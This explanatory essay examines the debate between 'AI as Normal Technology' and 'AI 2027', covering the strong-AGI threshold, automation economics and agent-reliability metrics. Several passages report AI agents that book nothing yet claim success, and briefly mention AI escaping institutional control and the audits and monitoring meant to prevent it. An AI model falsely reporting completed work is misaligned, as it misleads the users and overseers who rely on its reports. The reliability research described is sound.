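# When AI Stops Being a Normal Technology: Matching Top Humans at Reliability, Learning, Adapting and Generalizing

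## What do "normal" and "non-normal" AI mean?

In debates about artificial intelligence, a normal technology is one that people adopt gradually and that people and institutions stay in charge of, however transformative its effects. Electricity and the internet are the standard examples. Strong artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually everything people do, as well as the best of them and faster and cheaper. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI developed and deployed within the next decade would not be one. AI past that threshold is "non-normal".

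The essay's five authors come from two opposed camps. Three expect AI to radically transform the world within ten years. The other two expect its effects to build up over several decades, as electricity's did. Their argument has since reached a general audience. In October 2026, The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* put the question "What kind of technology is this?" at the center of American arguments about AI.

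### The two accounts of April 2025

On 3 April 2025 a new nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story. *AI 2027* predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain and has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race on. By April 2027 in the story, an American company has built a superhuman coder. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project describes that month as the last point in the scenario that feels anything like a robust prediction. After that month in the story, AI takes over more and more of the research that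 produces better AI, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI 2027 project, used to work on governance at OpenAI and left after losing confidence in how the company would behave. Eli Lifland is a forecaster with the top all-time score in the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and Thomas Larsen founded an AI safety advocacy group. Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, forecast chip supply, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable. The title caused some trouble, and in November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been the most likely single year in their forecasts, but that their median dates were later. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland described the trade-off they had made in writing a detailed forecast, which is less likely to come true than a vague one but gives people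 specific hypotheses to examine.

The rival account came out less than two weeks later, by coincidence. Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, wrote "AI as Normal Technology" for a symposium of the Knight First Amendment Institute, which published it on 15 April. "AI as Normal Technology" gives a causal account of how technologies come to affect societies and argues that AI will follow the same path. It contains no story or dates. When the AI 2027 team asks Narayanan and Kapoor what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will look much like 2025.

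The two accounts differ mainly over how fast the change will come and who will be in control while it happens, rather than how big it will be. Narayanan, too, compares AI to the Industrial Revolution.

### What "normal" claims

Narayanan and Kapoor make three claims when they call AI a "normal" technology. They describe present-day AI as a tool. They predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future and that its economic and social effects will take decades to arrive. They also argue that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful technologies, keep control of it, and avoid drastic policies that presuppose superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Someone may accept the first claim but doubt the second, agreeing that AI is a tool today but doubting that it will still be one in 2035. AI 2027 takes roughly this position.

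The word "normal" has misled people, so Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it does not mean mundane or predictable. Cars and social media were normal technologies, and both had social effects that few people predicted. They wrote that this is already true of chatbots, since the spread of AI companions surprised most observers. They would have preferred the title "AI as Technology", but thought it too weak to signal their opposition to talk of superintelligence. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, also took them to mean that AI is a technology in the line of electricity, the car and the internet, not that it is boring.

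Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so "normal" does not mean that AI will stop improving. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, interest in their essay surged, which they called strange because a weak product is not evidence for their view. Nor is a breakthrough evidence against it. This position is consistent, but it makes the thesis hard to test by watching what laboratories produce, and they concede that the thesis strikes many readers as almost a tautology. Their joint essay with the AI 2027 authors added a level of capability that would count against the thesis, which it had lacked until then.

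Narayanan and Kapoor explain in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that two fairly separate sets of arguments support calling AI "normal". The economic argument is that better capabilities do not remove the obstacles to adoption. The safety argument is that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend. They can use audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of such work. A reader can accept one argument and reject the other. AI could therefore stop being normal in two ways, though the joint essay uses one word for both. It could spread too fast for institutions to adjust, or it could escape their control.

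### From invention to diffusion

The economic argument rests on a sequence of stages defined in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Invention means developing new AI methods, and innovation means developing products and applications that use them. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, gives an example from law. A new large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is an invention. A legal research tool that runs on the model is an innovation. Diffusion occurs when law firms take up the tool in large numbers.

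Different things limit the speed of each stage. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. A similar cycle of practice and improvement took more than two decades for self-driving cars, because developers could not put a poor driver on public roads to collect data. For adoption, the number of users is a poor measure of how much a technology has changed people's work. One survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most of them used it seldom, so it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

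Sometimes a product works in testing but fails in use. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when the company checked it, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the diagnosis in old records but didn't help with patients who hadn't yet been diagnosed. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to remain generally slow wherever errors have serious consequences.

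Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical case is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric power source, left the belts and gears in place, and gained little. Electricity let a factory send power wherever it was needed, and the gains came once owners had rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they organized, hired and trained workers. Drawing on Paul A. David's work, Narayanan and Kapoor note that nearly 40 years passed after Edison's first central generating station before the benefits showed up in productivity statistics.

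In a July keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan applied the scheme to software, relabeling the stages as capabilities, products, early adoption and adaptation. Model capabilities improve quickly, and products such as coding agents let programmers use them. Early adopters at first let the agents write code largely unsupervised, and have since developed more careful methods. Adaptation would mean reorganizing the software industry, perhaps so much that companies write their own software instead of buying it. Narayanan thinks this last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in a field that adopted AI early.

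The analogy with electricity has one weak point, which matters once AI reaches the threshold. Electricity could not redesign a factory, so people had to do it, only as fast as people learn and reorganize. An AI system that could learn a business and reorganize it as well as the best managers could do some of the adapting itself.

### How the joint essay came about

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop. Kapoor, Larsen and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini joined the other participants in looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term, and were surprised when they failed to find any. Carlini then brought the wider group together and wrote a first draft based on conversations at the workshop and elsewhere. Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen reworked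 it until each was satisfied. It was published on 12 November 2025 in the newsletter of the magazine *Asterisk*, but Alexander and Dean did not sign it.

Two months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that there is little middle ground between the two accounts, because each is a coherent picture of cause and effect and a mixture would likely contradict itself. They added that if they were wrong, they would probably be entirely wrong. The joint essay accordingly names a condition instead of seeking a compromise between fast and slow. The two camps agree on what would follow if the condition were met, but disagree about whether it soon will be.

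The first claim is that AI is normal before strong AGI, and the paper describes what this means in practice. When AI can automate a task, the people who did it can probably switch to another. When AI automates one part of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so research speeds up, but not dramatically. AI is mostly a tool and cannot work alone for long periods. Industries hand over tasks slowly, as they gain confidence in the systems and build workflows around them. An observer could check each of these descriptions, so they are more useful than the comparison with electricity.

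The second claim is that strong AGI would not be normal if people develop and deploy it in the next decade. Kapoor and colleagues argue that such AI would be better than people at moving to new tasks as old ones are automated, so displaced workers could no longer rely on finding new tasks, as they usually do. In that world, Narayanan and Kapoor say, their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". They do not expect to see it soon, but the three AI 2027 authors think it more likely than not within the decade.

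### Two wordings of the threshold

The essay gives two different versions of the threshold. Its definition of strong AGI requires AI systems to do five things at least as well as top humans: learn, adapt, generalize to new situations, work on their own, and coordinate with one another. A few paragraphs later, the essay says that strong AGI must "by definition" equal or surpass the best people at four things: reliability, learning, adapting and generalizing.

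Both versions of the definition include learning, adapting and generalizing. Only the later version includes reliability, although it uses the words "by definition" to refer to the earlier one, which never mentions it. Reliability is easy to infer from the earlier definition, though. A system that does virtually everything just as well as people presumably does it as dependably, and nobody would leave a system to work alone if someone had to check every step.

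The shorter list's omissions of autonomy, coordination, speed and cost matter more. Autonomy may follow from the four listed abilities, since a reliable and adaptable worker needs little supervision. Coordination does not, because a system could be superb on its own and bad in a team, and most of what human organizations achieve depends on people dividing work and keeping one another informed. Low cost does not follow either. AI that equaled the best lawyers but cost ten times their fees would satisfy the four-part list and fail the full definition, and it would probably change very little. The shorter list is handier, but it is safest to read it as an abbreviation of the full definition.

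The long version also includes the phrase "humans in the cloud", which suggests an AI that runs on rented computers but works like a remote colleague, taking on a whole job, asking questions, and remembering what happened last month. That is a much higher bar than a program that performs a task on request. Kapoor and colleagues do not say whether they include physical work. "In the cloud" suggests work that people do through a computer, but "virtually everything humans can do" would seem to include plumbing and surgery.

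### The four abilities

They do not define the four abilities either, but one of their notes includes a useful example in which a client asks a travel agent for a flight to Paris.

Reliability means doing a task correctly and consistently under varied conditions, with failures that are rare, predictable and limited in harm. The travel agent may choose a flight that leaves earlier than the client would like, but she does not book London by accident or report a booking she never made. The note describes AI that gets lost in a website, books nothing, and then claims success.

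Learning means gaining lasting skill or knowledge from experience. After a few bookings, the agent knows that this client hates early departures and that one connection tends to go wrong. The agent then plans better trips the next year, without the client having to explain everything again.

Adapting is changing one's approach when goals, tools or conditions change during the work. If the airline's staff go on strike halfway through the booking, or the client decides to bring two children, the agent looks at trains or starts again with a different budget. She can adapt well even if she remembers none of it afterwards.

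Generalizing means performing well in situations unlike those in training. For example, a travel agent who has only sold holidays might be asked to get an orchestra's eighty players and their instruments to a country she has never dealt with. She has no routine for this, but she succeeds by using what she knows about customs, freight and anxious customers.

A single system must have all four abilities to meet the threshold. A worker can have some of them without the others. A travel clerk who makes no mistakes on a fixed set of routes is reliable but may learn nothing in twenty years, while one who adapts well in a crisis may be unreliable at routine tasks such as confirming a hotel booking.

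### The qualifiers

The definition opens with "something like", so it is approximate, but its qualifiers still matter a good deal to its meaning.

"Top" humans means the best practitioners, so an AI system that outperformed the average travel agent would still fall short if the best travel agents did better. "Top" could mean the best at each ability in general or the best in each occupation. A note to the essay suggests the latter, because it describes AI reaching top human level first at most jobs and later at nearly all of them.

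The phrase "at least as well" sets a minimum for every ability, so strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. A system that generalized better than any scientist but forgot each day's work overnight would not be strong AGI.

"Developed and deployed" sets two conditions. A laboratory demonstration meets only the first, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider less important because they hold that benefits and risks arise when people put AI to use. The word "deployed" also helps to reconcile the joint essay with their other writing. Their list of main essays, *at a glance*, includes one from May 2025 with the subtitle "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". They can accept a threshold in the joint essay because, in their view, crossing it in a laboratory would not cause those impacts. In the AI 2027 story, though, the most important use takes place inside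 the company, where AI speeds up the research on its successor. The joint essay does not address the important question of whether this internal use counts as deployment.

"In the next decade" means until about the end of 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor insisted on a time limit because their framework might remain useful along a slower path to strong AGI, and they consider the endpoint too distant to plan for. AI 2027, by contrast, expects AI to gradually become less normal as it approaches strong AGI. On this view, AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before the first such system exists, especially if a long time passes between AI matching top humans at most jobs and matching them at nearly all jobs.

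## Why would matching top humans change what automation does?

Machines have been taking over human work for at least 200 years, and most people who want a job still have one. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it usually move to tasks that machines do badly. The speed of this remaining human work then limits how much everyone gains. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to break this pattern at the threshold, because it would then be better than people at taking up new tasks too.

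### From one task to every task

The staff of a market research firm gather data, analyze it and present the results to clients. If AI learns to gather the data, the people who did that can move to analysis, or to a job that didn't exist before, such as checking the AI's sources. The firm produces more reports, but not vastly more, because every report still needs an analyst and a checker.

Now suppose the AI matches the best researchers at all four abilities. It is reliable, so the firm no longer needs the checker. It can learn analysis on the job, adapt when a client changes the brief, and generalize to an industry that nobody at the firm has studied. When the firm thinks of a new service, the AI can take it on before a person has finished retraining, so the displaced researchers have no new work to move into. No report has to wait for a person either, so human labor no longer limits the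 firm's output.

theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, puts the argument as a proof by induction. Assume that AI does everything better than people, and that AI ends up doing any job it does better. If AI creates no new jobs, it does all the existing ones. If it does create new jobs, it is better at those too, and the argument starts again. The car transformed transport without affecting how baristas make coffee, but a fully general technology could also take over whatever work the displaced drivers moved to.

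theahura considers the conclusion almost tautological once AI can do everything. It isn't quite, because being better at a job is not the same as ending up doing it. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary may still hire a secretary, since an hour of typing costs an hour of surgery. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it is the most serious objection to the argument.

### The arithmetic of the last tasks

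Suppose a project takes 100 hours of human work, and AI does a share f of it almost instantly. People still need 100 × (1 − f) hours for the rest, so the project can go at most 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Computer scientists use the same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much extra processors can speed up a program.

| Share of the work automated | Human hours left out of 100 | Largest possible speed-up |
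|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |
| 100% | 0 | No limit from human labor |

Most of the speedup comes from automating the last part of the work. In a 100-hour project, automating the first 50 hours doubles the speed, while going from 90% to 99% automation saves only nine hours but makes the project another ten times faster. AI that does 90% of a job makes it at most ten times faster, even though it may seem close to replacing people. In practice the speedup is smaller, because AI takes some time to do its share and people spend time checking it.

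At 100% the limit from human labor disappears, but others remain. Concrete still has to set, patients in a drug trial still take months to recover, and computing power is finite. So the formula doesn't imply infinite speed past the threshold.

It does show how closely the refuge and the limit are connected. Suppose the research firm has ten employees, five who gather data and five who analyze it, and AI takes over the gathering. If the five gatherers can learn analysis, the firm doubles its output. Otherwise, the five analysts work at the same rate as before, and the firm saves on wages but produces no more reports. Below the threshold, then, automation leads to growth because people can switch tasks.

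The formula assumes that every report needs every step in fixed proportions. A whole economy is more flexible, because people can buy more of what has become cheap and less of what hasn't. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions. When it is between zero and one, every task is still essential, but more of one can partly make up for less of another. When it is one or higher, an unlimited supply of a single task would be enough to make output unlimited.

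Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculated that if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs, and nothing else changed, output would grow by a factor of 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). When σ is 0.5, the exponent is one, which gives the simple formula again. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%.

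They then tried a much larger case, in which AI does all the work that people do at a computer, a third of the economy by their estimate. With σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, output rises by less than a fifth. It rises by half if σ is 0.5, and more than triples if σ is 0.75. They assume the displaced workers stay idle, so output would rise more if those workers found other jobs. The result depends heavily on σ, which nobody has been able to measure in an economy with this kind of AI. Jones and Tonetti cite Young's estimate of about 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labor, but it comes from older technologies.

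### What the economists' models add

The models behind such calculations divide production into tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. An early version by the economist Joseph Zeira implied that as machines took over more tasks, growth would speed up and the owners of machines would receive a rising share of income. Neither happened for most of the twentieth century.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, summarizes a reason that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested. Researchers can look for ways to automate old tasks, and they can also discover new ones. If they do both at the same rate, the automated fraction of tasks, the growth rate and the shares of income all stay constant. This formalizes the idea of new tasks as a refuge for workers, and it depends on people doing those tasks.

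Aghion and colleagues offer another explanation, based on prices. In their model, machines do a fraction β of the tasks and the whole workforce does the rest, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − β) times as much labor as when people did everything. Automated goods become plentiful and cheap, but people don't want unlimited quantities of them, so a growing share of spending goes to things that are still slow and expensive to produce. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it helps explain why agriculture became a small part of rich economies as farms became more productive.

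In this model, an economy could approach complete automation and still look normal. Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The fraction of tasks left to people shrinks toward zero, yet workers keep earning around two thirds of all income and growth stays steady.

Automating every task would raise growth far more than automating most of them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, making machines infinitely productive at 95% of tasks would multiply output by only about 3.6 when σ is 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the last 5%, which they put at half a percent a year. Their examples of such work include helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten classroom. If machines can do these things too, growth explodes. How soon that could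 happen depends on how fast automation spreads. When they extended the historical pattern of automation in American business, growth reached only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they made the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, their equations gave infinite income around 2060, which suggests the model no longer applies at that point.

There is some historical evidence for this. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had been confined to the tasks they already did in 1950, American business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, even if the machines had improved as much as they did. The estimate is shaky because they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period. If machines took over tasks at half the rate it reported, their yearly improvement could exceed people's by as little as 0.1 percentage points instead of 3.6.

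*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' growth forecasts and those of AI companies to their views of such bottlenecks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that bottlenecks delay AI's benefits but may hasten its harms, because breaking one essential part of a system is enough to break the whole. AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might do little for growth, yet help someone hack the financial system.

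### Are new tasks really new?

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, question whether new tasks would do much to protect workers from automation. They break work down into pieces far smaller than a job description, such as recalling a fact, judging a result, or reading a student's expression. At that level, innovation only recombines existing pieces. Prompt engineering, for instance, was a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before chatbots. If AI can already do all the pieces and combine them as well as people can, a new job made from them won't protect people. This is the most precise version of the joint essay's argument about switching tasks.

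Korinek and Suh rank the tasks that make up human work by how much computing a machine needs to do them. If there is no limit to how complex these tasks can be, machines will never be able to do all of them, and wages can rise forever if enough of the complex ones exist. But a human brain can do only a finite amount of computation, which suggests that there is a limit. In that case, machines will eventually be able to do every task, and wages will collapse.

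They simulated four futures. In one, automation continues at its traditional pace and wages rise along with output. In two others, machines become able to do everything, within 20 years in one and within five in the other. Output grows up to ten times as fast as in the first future, while wages rise for a time and then collapse. In the fourth, which is the most awkward for the joint essay, AI quickly automates a large part of human work but leaves a long tail of hard tasks. Wages still collapse, but later recover.

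Wages can collapse even while some work still needs people, if there are more workers than that work requires. The surplus workers have to compete with machines at automated tasks, where employers pay them no more than the machines cost. Since any other worker can be replaced by one of them, the wage falls for everybody. It recovers only when the economy has built enough machines to make human labor scarce again. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, a 2024 overview of the same scenarios, describes a race between automation, which lowers wages, and investment, which raises them.

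So AI could badly disrupt the labor market before it matched top humans at everything. AI 2027 allows for this, saying that AI may stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that slow adoption gives investment time to keep up, which would protect wages in the model.

### The objection from comparative advantage

Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* describes the economist's reply to people who compare humanity after AGI to ants, with nothing to offer a far more capable being. Humans and a superintelligence might still have useful things to exchange, because even a superintelligence has opportunity costs. Whatever it does uses resources that could have gone to something else.

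Suppose one unit of computing can make 100 of good A or 10 of good B in an hour, while a person can make one of either. AI is better at both, but it gives up ten of A for each B it makes, while the person gives up only one. It therefore makes sense for the person to make B. Each B she makes frees enough computing to make ten more of A, so she still has work and can earn up to ten times as much of A as she could make alone.

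But nobody will pay her more for an hour's work than it costs to rent the tenth of a unit of computing that could do the same work. If a unit rents for $50 an hour, she can earn at most $5 an hour, and if the rent falls to $5, at most 50 cents. A and B also become cheaper, so her wage may buy as much of them as before, but it may buy much less of something that computing can't produce, such as land.

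*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) explains why people can't remain the only producers of B as computing grows. If AI made only A, the economy would have ever more of A and a fixed amount of B, so at some point it would be worth using computing for B as well. Ricardo's theory of trade, the source of the idea of comparative advantage, doesn't require both partners to specialize. When a large country trades with a small one, the large country may make both goods, and its costs then set the prices.

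In the same example, growth shrinks workers' share of income. Suppose there are 1,000 workers, and consumers want equal numbers of A and B. With 100 units of computing, the workers together do what would otherwise take another 100 units, so they earn half of all income. With a million units, the economy produces about 5,000 times as much. Each worker's pay still buys as much of A and B as before, but workers together receive about 0.01% of income.

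Restrepo proves a general version of this result. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Growing food, producing energy and doing science are likely bottlenecks, while the arts and hospitality are probably supplementary. Given AGI and ever more computing, machines eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but their pay can't exceed the cost of the computing that would replace them, because employers would otherwise automate the work. Total output then grows with computing, and labor's share of income falls toward zero.

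In Restrepo's model, total wages are at least as high as before AGI, because a group of workers could always withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Korinek and Suh, by contrast, find that wages collapse. Much of the difference comes from what the workers would need in such a zone. Restrepo assumes that human skill is the only scarce resource at the start, so the workers can take everything they need with them. If they also need land, energy or factories, they have to outbid an AI economy that can make better use of those resources, and Restrepo acknowledges that his argument then fails. Comparative advantage means that trade with AI can benefit both sides, but it doesn't guarantee that a person's wage will cover rent and food.

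How soon this would happen depends on the supply of computing power as well as on what AI can do. Restrepo estimates that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and a single human brain 10¹⁶ or more. On these figures, humanity's brains still have tens of thousands of times the capacity of its computers. The comparison is rough, since a good program might do a person's work with far less computation than a brain uses. Still, for some years there might be too little computing power for the first strong AGI to replace most workers, even if it could do any one of their jobs.

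Scarce computing would also make the change more gradual. Restrepo expects wages in each occupation to move smoothly if computing limits automation, since firms would automate a task only when they had computing to spare. If computing is plentiful but automation requires a better algorithm, a discovery could let firms automate a group of workers' last protected task, suddenly cutting their wages.

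Even full automation might not cause explosive growth. In Restrepo's model, output grows at the same rate as computing, or faster by a constant multiple if AI also does science. Jones and Tonetti get explosive growth because in their model, growing output can be invested in more and better machines, which raise output again. Restrepo assumes a rate of growth for computing that a richer economy can't speed up. They therefore disagree about whether an economy run by AI could expand its chip factories and power stations ever faster, and AI's mastery of human tasks doesn't settle that.

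### Physical work, human service and legal duties

Physical work is the most obvious thing that AI in a data center can't do. If strong AGI covers only work done at a computer, electricians and nurses keep their jobs, and their work becomes the bottleneck. Restrepo avoids this problem by assuming that computers can control whatever machinery a task requires. theahura argues that physical jobs aren't safe either, because so much capital is flowing into robotics.

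AI as good as the best engineers would help design robots, but people or machines would still have to build and power millions of them. Moving a body over uneven ground also takes a lot of computation, even though it feels easy. Physical work is therefore likely to be the strongest limit on automation in the next decade, but only until the robots arrive. Even before then, physical jobs might offer workers little protection. Millions of former office workers would be competing for those jobs, which would push down the pay of the people already doing them.

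Some people will want a human therapist, waiter or musician however good the AI is. theahura expects this demand to be tiny, like the trade in handmade souvenirs, because buyers care more about quality than about who made a thing. Restrepo asks whether a parent would refuse a sick child the best possible diagnosis because it lacked a human touch. His example is persuasive about medicine, but less so about a concert or a friendly bar. The souvenir comparison also leaves out Baumol's effect. If AI makes most things nearly free, people will have more to spend on whatever is still scarce, which might include human company. Human company could become a large part of the economy if people refused substitutes. Restrepo thinks people would accept substitutes at some price, so he expects pay for such work to stay capped.

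The law can also reserve work for people. Korinek and Suh call such jobs "nostalgic jobs" and give judges and priests as examples. They find that enough nostalgic jobs could keep labor scarce and wages rising even when machines could do everything. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep the work of controlling AI and deciding how to use it, and legal duties could guarantee that they do.

Such duties limit how much automation can speed up a process. By the bottleneck formula, if the law reserves 1% of a process for humans, the process can go at most 100 times as fast as before. Korinek and Suh similarly find that slowing automation could benefit workers greatly, but would mean giving up a growing fraction of output. Firms and countries would be tempted to drop the requirement or keep it in name only. For example, an official might keep a job approving thousands of AI decisions a day without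 reading them, which wouldn't limit what the AI does.

### Jobs and adoption in late 2026

The joint essay predicts that, below the threshold, people will mostly be able to move to other tasks and industries will hand over work gradually. American employment data offer some check on this. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a November study by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The study found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, around 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

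The shortfall comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs, according to the study. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average, while it barely changed across the broader economy. This fits the idea that AI first takes over the routine tasks that firms used to give to beginners. But the researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

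Jobs elsewhere grew by far more than white-collar jobs shrank, which fits the prediction about switching but doesn't show that the same people moved. Someone who would have become a junior analyst may now be a nurse, a delivery driver or still at home, and national totals don't show which. The joint essay also describes people who lose one task and find another, but the people most affected here may be those who never got a first job. If firms stop training beginners, they may later lack the experienced staff who are supposed to do the tasks that AI can't.

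Changing jobs is often hard even when other jobs are available. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) project that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need to change jobs over the next decade, with a range of 6 million to 16 million. They think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, but only about one in seven of these workers could move with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. These projections suggest that "switching to another task" can mean years of study.

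Economists at the bank RBC also think it is too early to say that productivity growth has broken with the past. As computers and the internet spread through the economy, labor productivity sometimes grew by more than 3% a year, while the latest annual rate they cite is 0.8%. They find the weakest employment in finance, insurance and information services, where hopes for AI are highest.

*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, by the technology scholar who wrote *How to Think About Technology* (2026), argues that adoption looks ordinary too. Enthusiasts try the new tools and show others what is possible, while most people wait until a tool is clearly useful and easy to use. The paper bases this argument on earlier research into how technologies spread, without new measurements, and it concerns AI that still needs people to direct it.

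This evidence doesn't favor either camp, because both expect roughly normal statistics at this stage. By the bottleneck formula, automating half of all work would at most double the overall speed of work, so an economy on its way to strong AGI might look unremarkable until shortly before it arrived. Slow productivity growth in 2026 therefore doesn't refute AI 2027, nor does a fall in hiring refute "AI as Normal Technology".

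The data are also weakest on the new tasks that are supposed to keep people employed. Standard labor statistics can struggle to capture jobs that emerge from new technologies, according to Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs*. Government statisticians can track the decline in data-entry clerks because they have long had a category for them, but they may need years to create one for people who check an AI's sources.

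## What would it take to be as reliable as top humans?

The market research firm in the earlier example could do without its checker only if its AI were reliable. If the AI gets nine reports in ten right, the firm still needs her to find the tenth. The firm also has to worry about how bad that report is and whether anything about it would make a reader suspicious, which an average success rate doesn't show.

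### Booking a flight to Paris

The joint essay's test of reliability is booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. Kapoor and colleagues think AI might still sometimes fail "spectacularly" at this in 2029, by booking a flight to London or by booking nothing and reporting success.

A false confirmation does more damage than a reported failure, but a success rate counts each as one failure. A client who is told that a flight booking failed can try again straight away, while one who gets a false confirmation finds out at the airport.

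The essay mainly attributes AI's unreliability to a long tail of errors. Any single problem, such as a page that freezes just after payment, is rare, but there are so many possible problems that an agent keeps meeting new ones. An AI system might therefore do well on average and still behave far worse than any human in the worst case. The AI 2027 team and Narayanan and Kapoor all expect AI to be useful where a person can check its work, and agree that it may still be unfit for high-assurance settings in 2029. The AI 2027 team thinks developers will probably fix these flaws within ten years and plausibly within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

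### Four dimensions of reliability

Kapoor and Narayanan have since helped develop a way to measure this. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) examines how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries think about reliability, and finds four recurring concerns.

Consistency means handling the same request the same way each time. Robustness means coping when conditions change, for instance when the airline's website times out or the client words the request differently. Predictability means giving a useful warning of failure, so that the client knows which bookings to check. Safety means keeping the damage small when something does go wrong, such as a wrong departure time rather than an emptied bank account.

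They split these dimensions into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists results for 15 agents, and the last column below gives the lowest and highest scores on each metric.

| Dimension | Metric | What a high score means | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated runs all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Runs use similar kinds of action | 0.77–0.90 |
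| Consistency | Order of actions | Runs take the actions in a similar order | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Runs cost about the same | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy holds up when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy holds up when the request is reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
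| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence is higher on successes than on failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | Confidence is close to the actual outcome | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Few tasks involve a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm severity | Violations are mild when they happen | 0.39–0.88 |

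Outcome consistency has a simple formula. Suppose an agent tries the same task several times and succeeds in a share p of the runs. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting the result from one gives

consistency = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)².

An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time scores 0.64 on outcome consistency, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. The metrics are meant to separate reliability from accuracy, and people can plan around an agent that always fails at a certain task. The least accurate agent in the tracker succeeds on 16.7% of tasks, yet its outcome consistency is 0.80, higher than that of any agent that succeeds on about half of tasks.

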